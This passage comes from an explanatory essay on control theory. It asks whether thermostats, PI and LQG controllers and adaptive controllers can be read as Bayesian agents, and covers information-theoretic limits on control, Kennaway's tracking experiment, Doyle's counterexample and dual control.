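|---|---|---|---|---|
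| On, 19 | 20 | {20} | On | {19, 20, 21} |
| On, 20 | 21 | {21} | On | {19, 20, 21} |
| On, 21 | 22 | {22} | Off | {20, 21, 22} |
| Off, 22 | 21 | {21} | Off | {20, 21, 22} |
| Off, 21 | 20 | {20} | Off | {20, 21, 22} |
| Off, 20 | 19 | {19} | On | {19, 20, 21} |

The theorem is that a controller keeps the system in G by means of R if and only if the beliefs from step 3 update consistently, at least one of them is non-empty, and all of them fall within the attributed goal. The proof is short because each condition on the beliefs restates a condition on R. The beliefs update consistently exactly when the system never leaves R, and they fall within the goal exactly when R lies inside G.

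Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one covers controllers that sense only the outcome, and it also covers organisms that regulate their own internal state. But the beliefs in it are sets of possibilities. When the heater is on, the thermostat's belief rules out 22 degrees but doesn't make 20 any more or less likely than 21. Virgo and colleagues call this closely analogous to Bayesian updating and say that extending their theorem to random systems isn't obvious.

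Probabilities would be a problem even for this thermostat. Suppose the observer assigns each heater state a probability distribution over the temperature, and requires it to change exactly according to Bayes' rule. After a reading of 20, the distribution must give 20 a probability of 1, and after the next reading, 21, it must give 21 a probability of 1. But the heater is on for both readings, so the distribution has to be the same. The theorem therefore does not show that a thermostat has a prior in the Bayesian sense. The rod controller does have an exact probabilistic interpretation, because its dial setting always matches a Bayesian agent's estimate of the offset.

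The attributed beliefs also depend on what the observer counts as success. Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that should keep the room between 19 and 25 degrees. With that range as the good set and the largest possible R, the beliefs attributed to the thermostat above become {19, …, 24} when it is on and {20, …, 25} when it is off, although nothing in the device has changed.

Beliefs of this kind can be false. When the candle from the earlier example is beside the thermostat, the thermostat goes through its usual cycle of readings while the room is five degrees colder. Virgo and colleagues allow the attributed model to differ from the real surroundings, so an observer can keep the old interpretation and describe the thermostat as mistaken. Unlike the rule alone, this description shows that the thermostat is doing what would be right in a room without a candle, though the comparison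 with such a room comes from the observer.

### A filter that ignores its observations

Baltieri and colleagues proved a related result for the internal model principle. Once a controller has achieved perfect control and runs by itself, like the one that kept step with night, morning, noon and evening, an observer can interpret it as a Bayesian filter, a procedure that tracks a changing hidden state. This filter again uses possibilities instead of probabilities.

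This filter is odd because observations don't affect its beliefs. When the controller is in its "morning" state, the attributed belief is that it is morning, and the next belief will be that it is noon, whatever the sensors register. To keep this consistent, the attributed model of the world must not distinguish between outside states that correspond to the same controller state.

The beliefs also never overlap, since each outside state goes with just one controller state. The on/off thermostat differs in both ways, because its two beliefs both include 20 and 21 degrees and its next belief depends on the reading. So controllers that have an internal model in the engineer's sense get a Bayesian interpretation in which they learn nothing from their sensors, at least after control becomes perfect.

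### The doorstop

A doorstop satisfies the theorem of Virgo and colleagues too, as they point out. It has one internal state, one action and no varying input. If it holds the door open, the regulating set contains all the states of the door and its surroundings from which the door will stay open. The observer then attributes to the doorstop the belief that the world is in one of those states, and each update leaves this belief unchanged.

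They call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They place a detective at the other extreme, who rules out suspects as clues come in and whose changing internal state is needed to explain how the case gets solved. They expect many systems to lie in between, including the simple robots that artificial-life researchers have built to work with no apparent model. They think any theorem stating that every good regulator has a model must account for these robots, and theirs does so by allowing some models to be trivial.

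This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it makes the theorem much less useful as an answer to Kennaway. If both doorstops and detectives have beliefs in this sense, then learning that a thermostat has them tells us only that the thermostat works. Because of the equivalence, once the observer has chosen the environment, G and R, the interpretation fails only if the control fails, so it yields no prediction beyond successful control.

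### Could a Bayesian reading turn out wrong?

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models of the mind. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that such models are too loosely constrained when they ignore mechanisms, because most of their content comes from the hypotheses and priors the modeller picks. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data, and so make almost any behaviour look optimal.

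Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied in 2012 that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models. They argued that researchers should judge a framework by how fruitful it is and test the particular models built with it. They also denied that Bayesian modellers are committed to the view that people are optimal.

For controllers, the reply holds when the observer restricts the prior and the cost before looking at the device. Kalman's condition rules out the block with h = 1. The family of agents behind the PI controller also excludes some controllers, such as one with c = 3 and g = 4, because no two real numbers add up to 3 and multiply to 4. Kreindler and Jameson's costs exclude no such controllers. An observer who turns to those costs only after a narrower family has failed is doing what Bowers and Davis complained about.

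A restriction of this kind shows that a reading could have failed, but not that the device's internal state carries any information. Virgo and colleagues want a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation, and suggest that numerical measures might help to compare interpretations. Mutual information is a simple candidate. At a random moment in the whole-number thermostat's cycle, knowing whether the heater is on provides exactly a third of a bit of information about the temperature, out of about 1.9 bits in total. By this measure the thermostat's beliefs are nearly trivial, while the doorstop's state provides no information about anything.

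Baltieri and colleagues define trivial models more strictly, taking a model to be a mapping from one system to another. A model is trivial if the system it describes splits into two parts that don't affect each other and the model copies one of them. For example, a clock is a trivial model of the clock and the weather together, and nobody can learn about the weather from it.

The internal states a system needs also depend on what they are supposed to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks: predicting observations from actions, predicting actions from observations, and predicting the whole course of the interaction. Each task has its own smallest sufficient set of states. For the thermostat, "on" and "off" are enough to predict what the heater will do, given future temperature readings.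 Predicting the temperature under arbitrary heating commands takes a separate state for every temperature, so the heater's single bit is a very poor summary of the room. Predicting the thermostat and the room together takes six states, one for each step of the cycle.

A more demanding test is to change one ingredient and check whether the rest stay the same. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed this test for human vision in 2009 and called it Bayesian transfer. An agent that really has separate beliefs and preferences should keep its beliefs when only the cost function changes. If the two agents that both produced o = 5e + 4·∫e dt are each given a new cost function for which a = 2, the one that expected slow drift (L = 1) should switch to o = 3e + 2·∫e dt, and the one that expected rapid drift (L = 4) should switch to o = 6e + 8·∫e dt. An ordinary PI controller has no input for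 the new cost function, so it will keep using 5 and 4 until an engineer changes them.

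## How much information does control require?

Several theorems show that control requires information, and how much, but a controller can gather and use information without handling it as a Bayesian would. Some of Kennaway's readers defended the Bayesian account without attributing a prior or a cost function to the controller, arguing that a working controller must share mutual information with its surroundings. On Yudkowsky's view, a mind gains such information only by revising its beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, so the controller would have to be doing something Bayesian.

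### Measuring shared information

The mutual information between a state X and an action C is the average amount by which knowing C reduces the entropy of X:

I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C)

In the earlier weather table, cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, so the weather has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Suppose a regulator turns on the heater in cold weather and the fan in mild or hot weather. If the heater is running, it must be cold. If the fan is running, which happens two-thirds of the time, mild and hot weather are still equally likely, so one bit of entropy remains. H(X | C) is therefore 0.67 bits, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

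Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the fan runs in cold weather and the heater runs in mild or hot weather. The actions carry as much information about the weather as before, but the room is never comfortable. We therefore can't use mutual information to distinguish a sensible response from a perverse one.

### Requisite variety

In 1956 Ashby, later a co-author of the good regulator theorem, published a limit on regulation called the law of requisite variety. It applies when, under any fixed action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has two actions, it must use one action for at least four disturbances, which lead to at least four different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of actions.

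There is a similar limit for entropy. If D is the disturbance, R the action and Z the outcome, then

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R)

The mutual information between the disturbance and the regulator's actions can't exceed the entropy of the actions, but it can be much smaller. A regulator that picks at random from a thousand actions has plenty of variety, but its actions carry no information about the disturbance, so it can't reduce the entropy of the outcome below H(D), the entropy of the disturbance.

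The weather table doesn't meet Ashby's condition, because the fan makes the room comfortable in both mild and hot weather. Some plants, including this one, remove part of the uncertainty by themselves. The formula would give an outcome entropy of at least 0.67 bits for the heater-and-fan regulator, but the room is always comfortable, so the entropy is zero.

### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, allowed for such plants by counting separately the entropy that a controller can remove without feedback. Let X be the state before the controller acts and X′ the state afterwards. Their theorem is

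H(X) − H(X′) ≤ Δmax + I(X; C)

where Δmax is the largest reduction in entropy that any open-loop controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit that a feedback controller gathers can remove at most one bit more than this.

Let X be the room's condition with both devices off: cold, comfortable or hot. If the room is never cold, and comfortable and hot are equally likely, a fan that always runs removes one bit of entropy. No open-loop controller does better from any starting distribution, so Δmax is 1 bit. When all three conditions are equally likely, the heater-and-fan regulator removes 1.58 bits, so it must gather at least 0.58 bits of information about X, and it gathers 0.92.

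Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions it does the same as an open-loop controller that always takes c, but the states it acts on have the distribution P(X | c). It therefore can't remove more than Δmax:

H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − Δmax

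Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − Δmax. Since H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C), the total reduction H(X) − H(X′) is at most H(X) − H(X | C) + Δmax, which is I(X; C) + Δmax.

Touchette and Lloyd use Bayes' rule in their proof to work out P(X | c) from the controller's rule, P(c | X). The regulator only has to turn on the heater or the fan, which it can do without applying Bayes' rule.

Δmax is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve across all starting distributions. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, shows that the inequality would be false if Δmax were the best open-loop result from the same starting distribution. In its example, states and actions are strings of five bits. If the action matches the state, the next state is 00000. Otherwise it is one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two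 strings. A controller that can tell them apart has one bit of information, always matches the state, and reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. An open-loop controller has to guess, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because an open-loop controller that starts from a known state can keep the entropy at zero, which makes Δmax zero.

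A controller can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a proportional controller that takes one noisy reading of a deviation and subtracts a fixed fraction of it, the gain. With the variances from the rod example, 2 for the deviation and 2 for the gauge's noise, the reading carries half a bit of information about the deviation. The result depends on the gain:

| Gain | Information gathered (bits) | Variance afterwards | Entropy removed (bits) |
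|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 (wired backwards) | 0.5 | 10 | −1.16 |

Touchette and Lloyd found that the controller makes full use of its information when the gain is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the deviation and N is the variance of the noise. Bayes' rule gave the same gain for the rods. The other two controllers gather just as much information, but neither is Bayes-optimal for this problem. The amount of information a controller shares with its surroundings therefore can't show that its rule is Bayesian.

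### The data-rate theorem

A controller needs a steady supply of information if the system it controls amplifies small differences. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a simple chaotic system in which each value x leads to r·x·(1 − x). At one setting of r, uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step. To hold x within a given interval, the controller therefore needs a sensor that locates x to within an interval 1.5 times narrower. In simulations of about 10,000 runs, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to this limit. A controller whose sensor had normally distributed noise did worse than the corresponding limit for its readings.

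The data-rate theorem states the requirement exactly for linear plants. Suppose a quantity doubles at each step, a random disturbance of at most one unit then moves it up or down, and the controller adds a correction. The controller receives one of M symbols per step from a sensor. If the quantity lies somewhere in an interval of width w, the best the sensor can do is divide the interval into M equal parts and report which part contains it. The part has width w/M, the doubling stretches it to 2w/M, and the disturbance adds two units:

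w(next) = 2w/M + 2

With two symbols, or one bit per step, the width grows by two units every step. With three symbols, it settles at six units. Controlling the plant therefore requires more than one bit per step. If the number of symbols can vary from step to step, any average above one bit is enough.

For a quantity that grows by a factor a ≥ 1 per step, the smallest fixed number of symbols needed to stabilize it is the first whole number greater than a. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that this number is enough even if the disturbances have no upper limit, provided that very large ones are rare enough.

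The information requirements of a plant's independent modes add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the lower limit for a linear plant without noise as the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes, where λ is the factor by which a mode grows at each step. If one mode doubles and another quadruples at each step, the limit is 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. If the link from the sensor makes errors, it must meet a stricter standard, which *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* calls anytime capacity.

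The theorem requires no information from a thermostat in an ordinary house, because with the heating off, the indoor temperature drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays bounded. But a bounded temperature can still be freezing, so the thermostat needs information to keep the house near the 20 degrees its owner wants.

Even where the theorem does require information, a simple rule can be enough. Suppose the quantity grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and the disturbance is again at most one unit. An on/off controller that subtracts 3 whenever the quantity is positive and adds 3 whenever it is negative keeps it between −4 and 4, if it starts there. The controller receives one bit per step and stores nothing. According to Kostina and colleagues, no one-bit scheme can guarantee a narrower range.

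The fixed rule fails if disturbances have no upper limit, because one will eventually push the quantity too far for the rule to bring it back. Kostina and colleagues' scheme handles this by occasionally using a bit to check whether the quantity is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the scheme widens the range until it contains the quantity again. The controller has to remember this range, which an observer might call a belief, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the values inside it.

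*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) discusses other information limits that hold for any stabilizing controller that doesn't use future readings, whether it learns or follows a fixed linear rule. Because these limits apply equally to both kinds of controller, they can't be evidence that a particular controller is learning or that it is following a fixed rule.

### The hand and the hidden disturbance

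Kennaway's 2009 challenge included an experiment that seems to show control with almost no information. A person uses a mouse to keep a moving mark on a screen aligned with a fixed one. The moving mark's position is the sum of the mouse position and a randomly drifting disturbance that the program never displays. When Kennaway tried it, the correlation between the mouse and the disturbance was −0.987. The correlation between the mouse and the mark in such tasks is close to zero. The person's hand movements closely oppose a disturbance they can't see, yet seem unrelated to the mark they are watching. Kennaway described the mutual information between perception and action as close to zero.

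Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how a simple integral controller produces the same pattern. Let P be the perceived position, O the output and D the disturbance. With a reference of zero, the equations are

dO/dt = −k·P

P = O + D

Good control keeps P close to zero, so O has to stay close to −D. This explains the strong negative correlation. For the other one, note that P is proportional to the rate of change of O. The average product of the two over a time T is

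(1/T)·∫ O·P dt = −(1/kT)·∫ O·(dO/dt) dt = −[O(T)² − O(0)²] / (2kT)

The output stays within limits, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average of P also goes to zero, so O and P are uncorrelated over a long run. This doesn't depend on the value of k or the shape of the disturbance. In a simulated run of 1,000 seconds, Kennaway found correlations of −0.999 between O and D, 0.002 between O and P, and 0.043 between P and D. The last two are too small to distinguish from zero.

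The controller nevertheless receives all its information about the disturbance through P. For normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½·log₂(1 − ρ²). With the correlation of −0.999, the output at any moment carries about 4.5 bits of information about the disturbance, while the reading at that moment carries only about a thousandth of a bit. But apart from its starting value, the output is the running total of past readings multiplied by −k, so together those readings must carry at least 4.5 bits.

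A single value of O or P can also carry information about the other when their correlation is near zero. If the disturbance is a sine wave, plotting O against P gives an ellipse, so each value narrows the other down to two possibilities even though the correlation is zero. With irregular disturbances, the relation is harder to see. Kennaway illustrates this with a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies randomly and the samples are far enough apart, there is almost no mutual information between voltage and current, but measurements close together in time reveal the relation.

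The tracking result isn't evidence against the Bayesian account either, because the Bayes-optimal controller produces the same pattern as the mouse. In the rod example, each rod's deviation is the error in the Bayesian agent's estimate of the offset, and the dial setting is minus that estimate. A correct Bayesian's errors are uncorrelated with its estimates, so the deviation is uncorrelated with the dial setting.

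### When correlations hide causes

The pattern is a problem for anyone trying to learn causes from data without experiments. Many methods represent causes as a network, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and look for the networks that fit the observed correlations. They typically assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only if the network's structure makes them so. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that two established families of methods still usually rely on this assumption.

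Faithfulness can fail when a cause acts along two paths whose effects cancel exactly, which seems to require an unlikely coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites a proof that violations have probability zero in certain networks without loops, but it also reports that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples, where a weak dependence can look like independence.

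Kennaway's violations of faithfulness can occur without a coincidence or a small sample. In the integral controller, D affects P, while P and O affect each other. A method that assumed faithfulness would connect D directly to O and leave P out. Collecting more data or changing the gain wouldn't correct this mistake. Kennaway points out that the data fit a causal network other than the real one, so the usual checks for unfaithful data won't detect the problem.

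Knowing what the disturbances are may not help much. In another simulation, the experimenter could measure disturbances that accounted for 90% of the variance. P equals the sum of the output and all the disturbances, but the sum of the output and the measured disturbances correlated only 0.13 with P. The controller kept P so steady that the unmeasured disturbances were far larger than the variation in P.

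Kennaway concludes that methods requiring faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems. The argument is convincing for methods that compare simultaneous values. But a researcher with rapid and accurate measurements of the integral controller could calculate the output's rate of change, which has a correlation of exactly −1 with P. Slow or noisy measurements would hide this correlation. An experimenter can also push on a variable that ought to move. If it hardly moves, and something else changes to oppose the push, a controller is probably acting on it.

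### The algorithmic regulator

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) revisits the claim that good regulators contain models, but measures information without assigning probabilities to the weather or the controller's actions. It uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

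Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and considers a record of some output of the world, such as the room temperature. Two quantities matter:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on)

M is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model whenever M is positive. This is close to the broad definition that one of Kennaway's readers proposed. The regulator is good if Δ is positive, meaning that switching it on makes the record simpler.

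The theorem concerns an observer who sees the record with the regulator on and tries to guess which programs produced it. The observer's prior halves the probability of a program for each extra bit of length. The posterior probability of any particular pair then satisfies

P(W, R | record) ≤ C·2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof combines two facts. The posterior falls by half for each bit by which the joint description of W and R exceeds K(record). And W can't be much simpler than the record with the regulator off, since W produces that record by itself.

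Ruffini's conclusion that a large Δ makes a small M exponentially unlikely is too strong. If a door bangs irregularly in the wind and the record of its movements takes 10,000 bits to describe, a doorstop that reduces the record to a constant makes Δ nearly 10,000. If the doorstop's program is 100 bits long, M can't be much more than 100, because two programs can't share more information than the shorter one contains. The inequality then gives the true explanation a probability of at most about C·2^(−9,900). But any other explanation of the banging also has to include a complicated world. The low probability mostly reflects the complexity of the wind, and doesn't show that the doorstop shares thousands of bits with it.

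The definition of a good regulator has problems too. Ruffini counts an on/off thermostat as good because its regular cycle is easier to describe than the temperature of an unregulated room. In steady weather, though, an unheated room settles at a constant temperature, which is even easier to describe, so Δ would be negative. Ruffini advises choosing a record that isn't trivially simple when the regulator is off. The theory also assumes no random noise. No program can compute K for every string, so researchers would have to use compressed file sizes, which give only upper limits on K.

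Ruffini suggests only that the regulator behaves as if it were making the record as simple as possible, not that it calculates any of these quantities. The posterior in the theorem is the observer's, just as Touchette and Lloyd themselves applied Bayes' rule in their proof. Control often requires information, and controlling an unstable plant requires it at a definite rate, but none of these theorems implies that the controller computes a posterior.

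## Why can a fixed controller outperform one that learns?

A Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power never does worse, on average under its own prior, than a controller with a fixed rule. The fixed rule is one of the policies the agent compares, so the agent would adopt it if no other policy were better. A fixed controller can therefore outperform the agent only by luck or because of one of two problems common in engineering: the agent's prior describes the plant inaccurately, or the agent cannot carry out the full calculation.

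### How narrow is the range?

One of Kennaway's readers suggested that fixed rules work when conditions stay within a narrow enough range. Engineers measure this range, and it can be surprisingly wide. The controller of the rod-cutting machine moves its dial by K = 0.5 times each measured deviation. This is the Bayes-optimal rule if one unit on the dial changes the length by one unit. Suppose that a wrong gear makes it change the length by g units instead, so that z = b + g·u. The deviation then follows

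z(next) = (1 − 0.5·g)·z + w − 0.5·g·v

Deviations die away if the factor 1 − 0.5·g lies between −1 and 1, which is true for any g between 0 and 4.

| g | Factor | Mean of z² if q = 1 and r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 7.33 |
| 4 | −1 | Grows without limit |

The designer can be wrong about the size of g by a factor of two in either direction, and the loss rises by half at most. But if the designer gets the sign of g wrong, each deviation is 1.5 times the one before, so an error of one unit grows to more than 57 units after ten rods.

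*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) defines the two usual measures of this tolerance. The gain margin is the smallest change in gain that makes the loop unstable, and the phase margin is the smallest additional lag that does so, measured in degrees of a cycle. Engineers usually want a phase margin of at least 30 degrees, and the rod controller has about 75.

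Delay reduces both margins and, if long enough, eliminates them. If the gauge stands further down the line, so that each reading arrives one rod late, the upper limit on g falls from 4 to 2. With a delay of two rods, the limit is 1.24. With three, it is 0.89, so the controller is unstable even if the gear is right. *Different Perceptions of PID Control in the Mechatronic and Process Control Worlds* (Abramovitch, 2025) describes a similar pattern in typical industrial processes, where changing the strength and speed of the plant by 20% has relatively little effect, but delay sets a fundamental limit.

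Limits on the output cause a different failure, which engineers call integrator windup. Suppose the dial can't go below −10. It has already reached that limit, and an offset of 12 lasts for another 20 rods. If we ignore noise, each rod is 2 too long, so the rule keeps subtracting 1 from its stored number, which falls to −30 while the dial stays at −10. When the offset returns to zero, the next five rods are each 10 too short, because the stored number has to climb above −10 before the dial moves.

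Abramovitch shows a common remedy, back calculation, which feeds the difference between the requested output and the actual one back into the integral. With s for the stored number and u for the actual dial setting, one version for the rods is

s(next) = s − K·y − K·(s − u)

Bayes' rule gives this formula for an agent that knows where the dial is. The stored number now levels off at −12, and only one rod is 10 too short. The Bayesian calculation improves on the simple rule here, but the improved rule is also fixed.

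### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

The rod controller is both optimal for its model and robust. Kalman's condition for optimality guarantees similar robustness for any linear plant of the kind he studied, in which the controller measures the whole state. The gain can rise by any amount or fall by up to half without making the system unstable, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. It was unclear whether LQG controllers, which have to estimate the state from noisy readings, had any such guarantee until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they do not.

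Doyle's counterexample is a small unstable plant:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller sees only y, and its designer takes m to be 1. The noise v has a variance of 1 and w has a variance of σ². The cost is the long-run average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A worked version, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), derives the optimal controller. Its Kalman filter corrects both estimates with the same gain, d = 2 + √(4 + σ²), and its output is −f times the sum of the estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). If the real m differs from 1, the loop can be stable only if

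d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

The second condition requires m < 1 + 1/(d·f). Since d and f are always above 4, an m of 1.0625 is too high whatever the noise and the costs. If d and f are both 10,000, the loop is unstable when m is one millionth above 1. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version that becomes unstable when the gain increases by 0.07%. A controller that could measure x₁ and x₂ directly would be stable for any m above 2/f, which is always less than a half.

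The weakness comes from the filter, which assumes that m is 1 when it predicts the effect of each output. When f is large, the outputs are large too, so even a small error in m has a substantial effect on the plant. The filter treats this effect as noise, so the next output is based on a mistaken estimate.

Doyle's plant is artificial, but the problem also occurs in real ones. Each detector of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO has more than 300 controllers, which engineers have mostly designed by hand. MacMillan and McCuller calculated LQG controllers for one of the mirror angles and found that all had phase margins below 10 degrees. They obtained acceptable margins by adding a limit on how much the loop may amplify a signal at any frequency. This limit is a standard tool of robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in the model.

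However, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that a given LQG design tolerates some error in its model, and how much depends on the plant. Doyle's result therefore shows only that optimality under a model doesn't guarantee robustness, not that LQG controllers are generally fragile. The designer has to check the margins separately.

### Adaptive controllers that became unstable

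If a controller depends on a number that may be wrong, one solution is to let it learn the number. By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would stabilize any plant in a broad class, provided the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happens when the designer's assumptions about that structure are slightly wrong.

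In their main example, the designer assumes the plant dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real plant also has a fast, well-damped response that the model leaves out, with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). It delays slow changes in the output by about 0.13 seconds. The controller's rule is

u = k_r·r + k_y·y

with k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65 at the start. A second loop compares the plant with a reference model, which simulates the response the designer wants. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on.

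| Reference r | Disturbance added to the measured output | Length of run (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin 8t | None | 20 | Stable |
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin 16.1t | None | 20 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 16.1t | 72 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 8t | 560 | Unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1,120 | Unstable |

The plant's lag reaches half a cycle at a frequency of 16.1, so corrections push the wrong way. But the last two rows show that the disturbance doesn't have to be at a special frequency.

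The constant disturbance is the easiest case to follow. With the reference at zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so the error is the measured output y itself, and the second loop changes k_y at the rate

dk_y/dt = −y²

This is never positive. At each value of k_y, the output settles at y = 3/(1 − 2·k_y), which is about 1.3 at the start and never reaches zero. So k_y keeps falling until it passes −17, where the real plant becomes unstable. By this formula, that takes about 800 seconds. A disturbance a tenth as large would take a hundred times as long, with the same result. A controller that kept k_y at −0.65 would have left the output 1.3 units off but stayed stable.

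Karl Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, offered another explanation in a commentary printed after Rohrs and colleagues' paper. A constant reference provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the algorithm adjusts two. For example, with r = 2 and no disturbance, the output settles at 2 whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. This holds for k_r = 1.15 and k_y = −0.65, and also for k_r = 10.5 and k_y = −10. Disturbances can then push the gains along this line. Åström proposed using a reference that varies slowly, but strongly enough to determine both gains, or switching off the adaptation when the data are uninformative.

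Later work made adaptive control safer. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* reviews this and other unexpected instabilities and their remedies. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness for linear plants with measurable states, using an algorithm that lets the controller keep learning but holds the adapted parameters within a boundary its designer fixed beforehand. In the last row of the table, a boundary at k_y = −10 would have stopped the drift in time.

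These algorithms assign no probabilities, so their failures are evidence against some ways of learning, and not directly against Bayesian ones.

### Acting in order to learn

A full Bayesian would also learn differently. In the early 1960s, Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain plant must both steer the plant and probe it to improve later control. Feldbaum called this dual control. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) describes how each input incurs a loss now and determines how much the next measurement reveals.

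The rod machine shows why probing matters. Suppose the offset is known to be 4 and doesn't drift, but there is an even chance that someone has wired the dial backwards, so that g is either 1 or −1. The average of g is zero. An agent that treated this average as the true value would leave the dial alone and learn nothing about the wiring. Each rod would then have a squared error of 16, for a total of 160 over ten rods. If the agent instead sets the dial to −4, the first rod is either exact or 8 too long, so its average squared error is 32. With the usual gauge noise, the agent can then identify the wiring from the reading with about a 1 in 400 chance of error, so the other nine rods add very little to the expected total. With only one rod left to cut, it would be better to leave the dial alone.

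A fixed rule is a poor choice here, since K = 0.5 fails completely for one of the two signs. Similarly, in a simulation from *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020), the best strategy spends the first fifth of the run using extreme outputs to learn about the plant, then applies what it has learned.

The exact calculation is rarely possible, because the agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) treats a very simple case with one unknown number, where a mean and a variance describe the belief. Its method covers the possible beliefs with a grid of 121 × 81 = 9,801 points and repeatedly searches for the best input at each one. Adding four more quantities with 100 values each would bring the grid to almost a trillion points. In the 2020 work, three dimensions already required a grid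 so coarse that the result had a cost of 43.0, against 35.3 for a different method. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), optimal dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases, and engineers rely on many approximations.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that theorists responded by asking when probing gains nothing. Probing gains nothing in the standard LQG problem, for example, because the controller's actions don't affect the uncertainty of its estimate. When the strength of the plant's response is uncertain, probing usually becomes worthwhile and the simple LQG rule is no longer optimal.

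Learning also takes data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that use N earlier experiments to design a controller. Beyond a certain amount of data, the performance gap between the resulting controller and the best one can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/N, for plants near a given plant. With less data, a method that ignores the experiments and always returns the same robust controller can keep this gap within a fixed bound for all these plants. A learning method can reliably outperform that fixed controller only once N is large enough.

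A learner can need a very large amount of data for plants like Doyle's. In Lee and colleagues' version, one number sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on output. Making that number 100 times smaller hardly changes the cost of the best controller, but a learner then needs about 1,000 times as much data to come equally close to that cost. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which running a nearly optimal controller without deliberate probing produces no information about a parameter its designer needs.

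### Was the prior to blame?

Bayesians can reply that none of this counts against Bayesian reasoning. In Doyle's example, the designer's prior gave probability 1 to m = 1, but the real m was different. The adaptive controllers in the Rohrs example were designed on the assumption that the plant had no fast response. An agent that had considered these possibilities would have acted more cautiously or looked for evidence about them.

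This diagnosis is right, but it is hard to act on. Rohrs and colleagues argue that every physical plant has fast responses missing from its model, and that trying to model them all is futile. If the true plant isn't among the hypotheses, more data won't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate then converges to the best of the wrong models, and that the controller may be very sensitive to the remaining error. But adding hypotheses leads back to the calculations that nobody can carry out.

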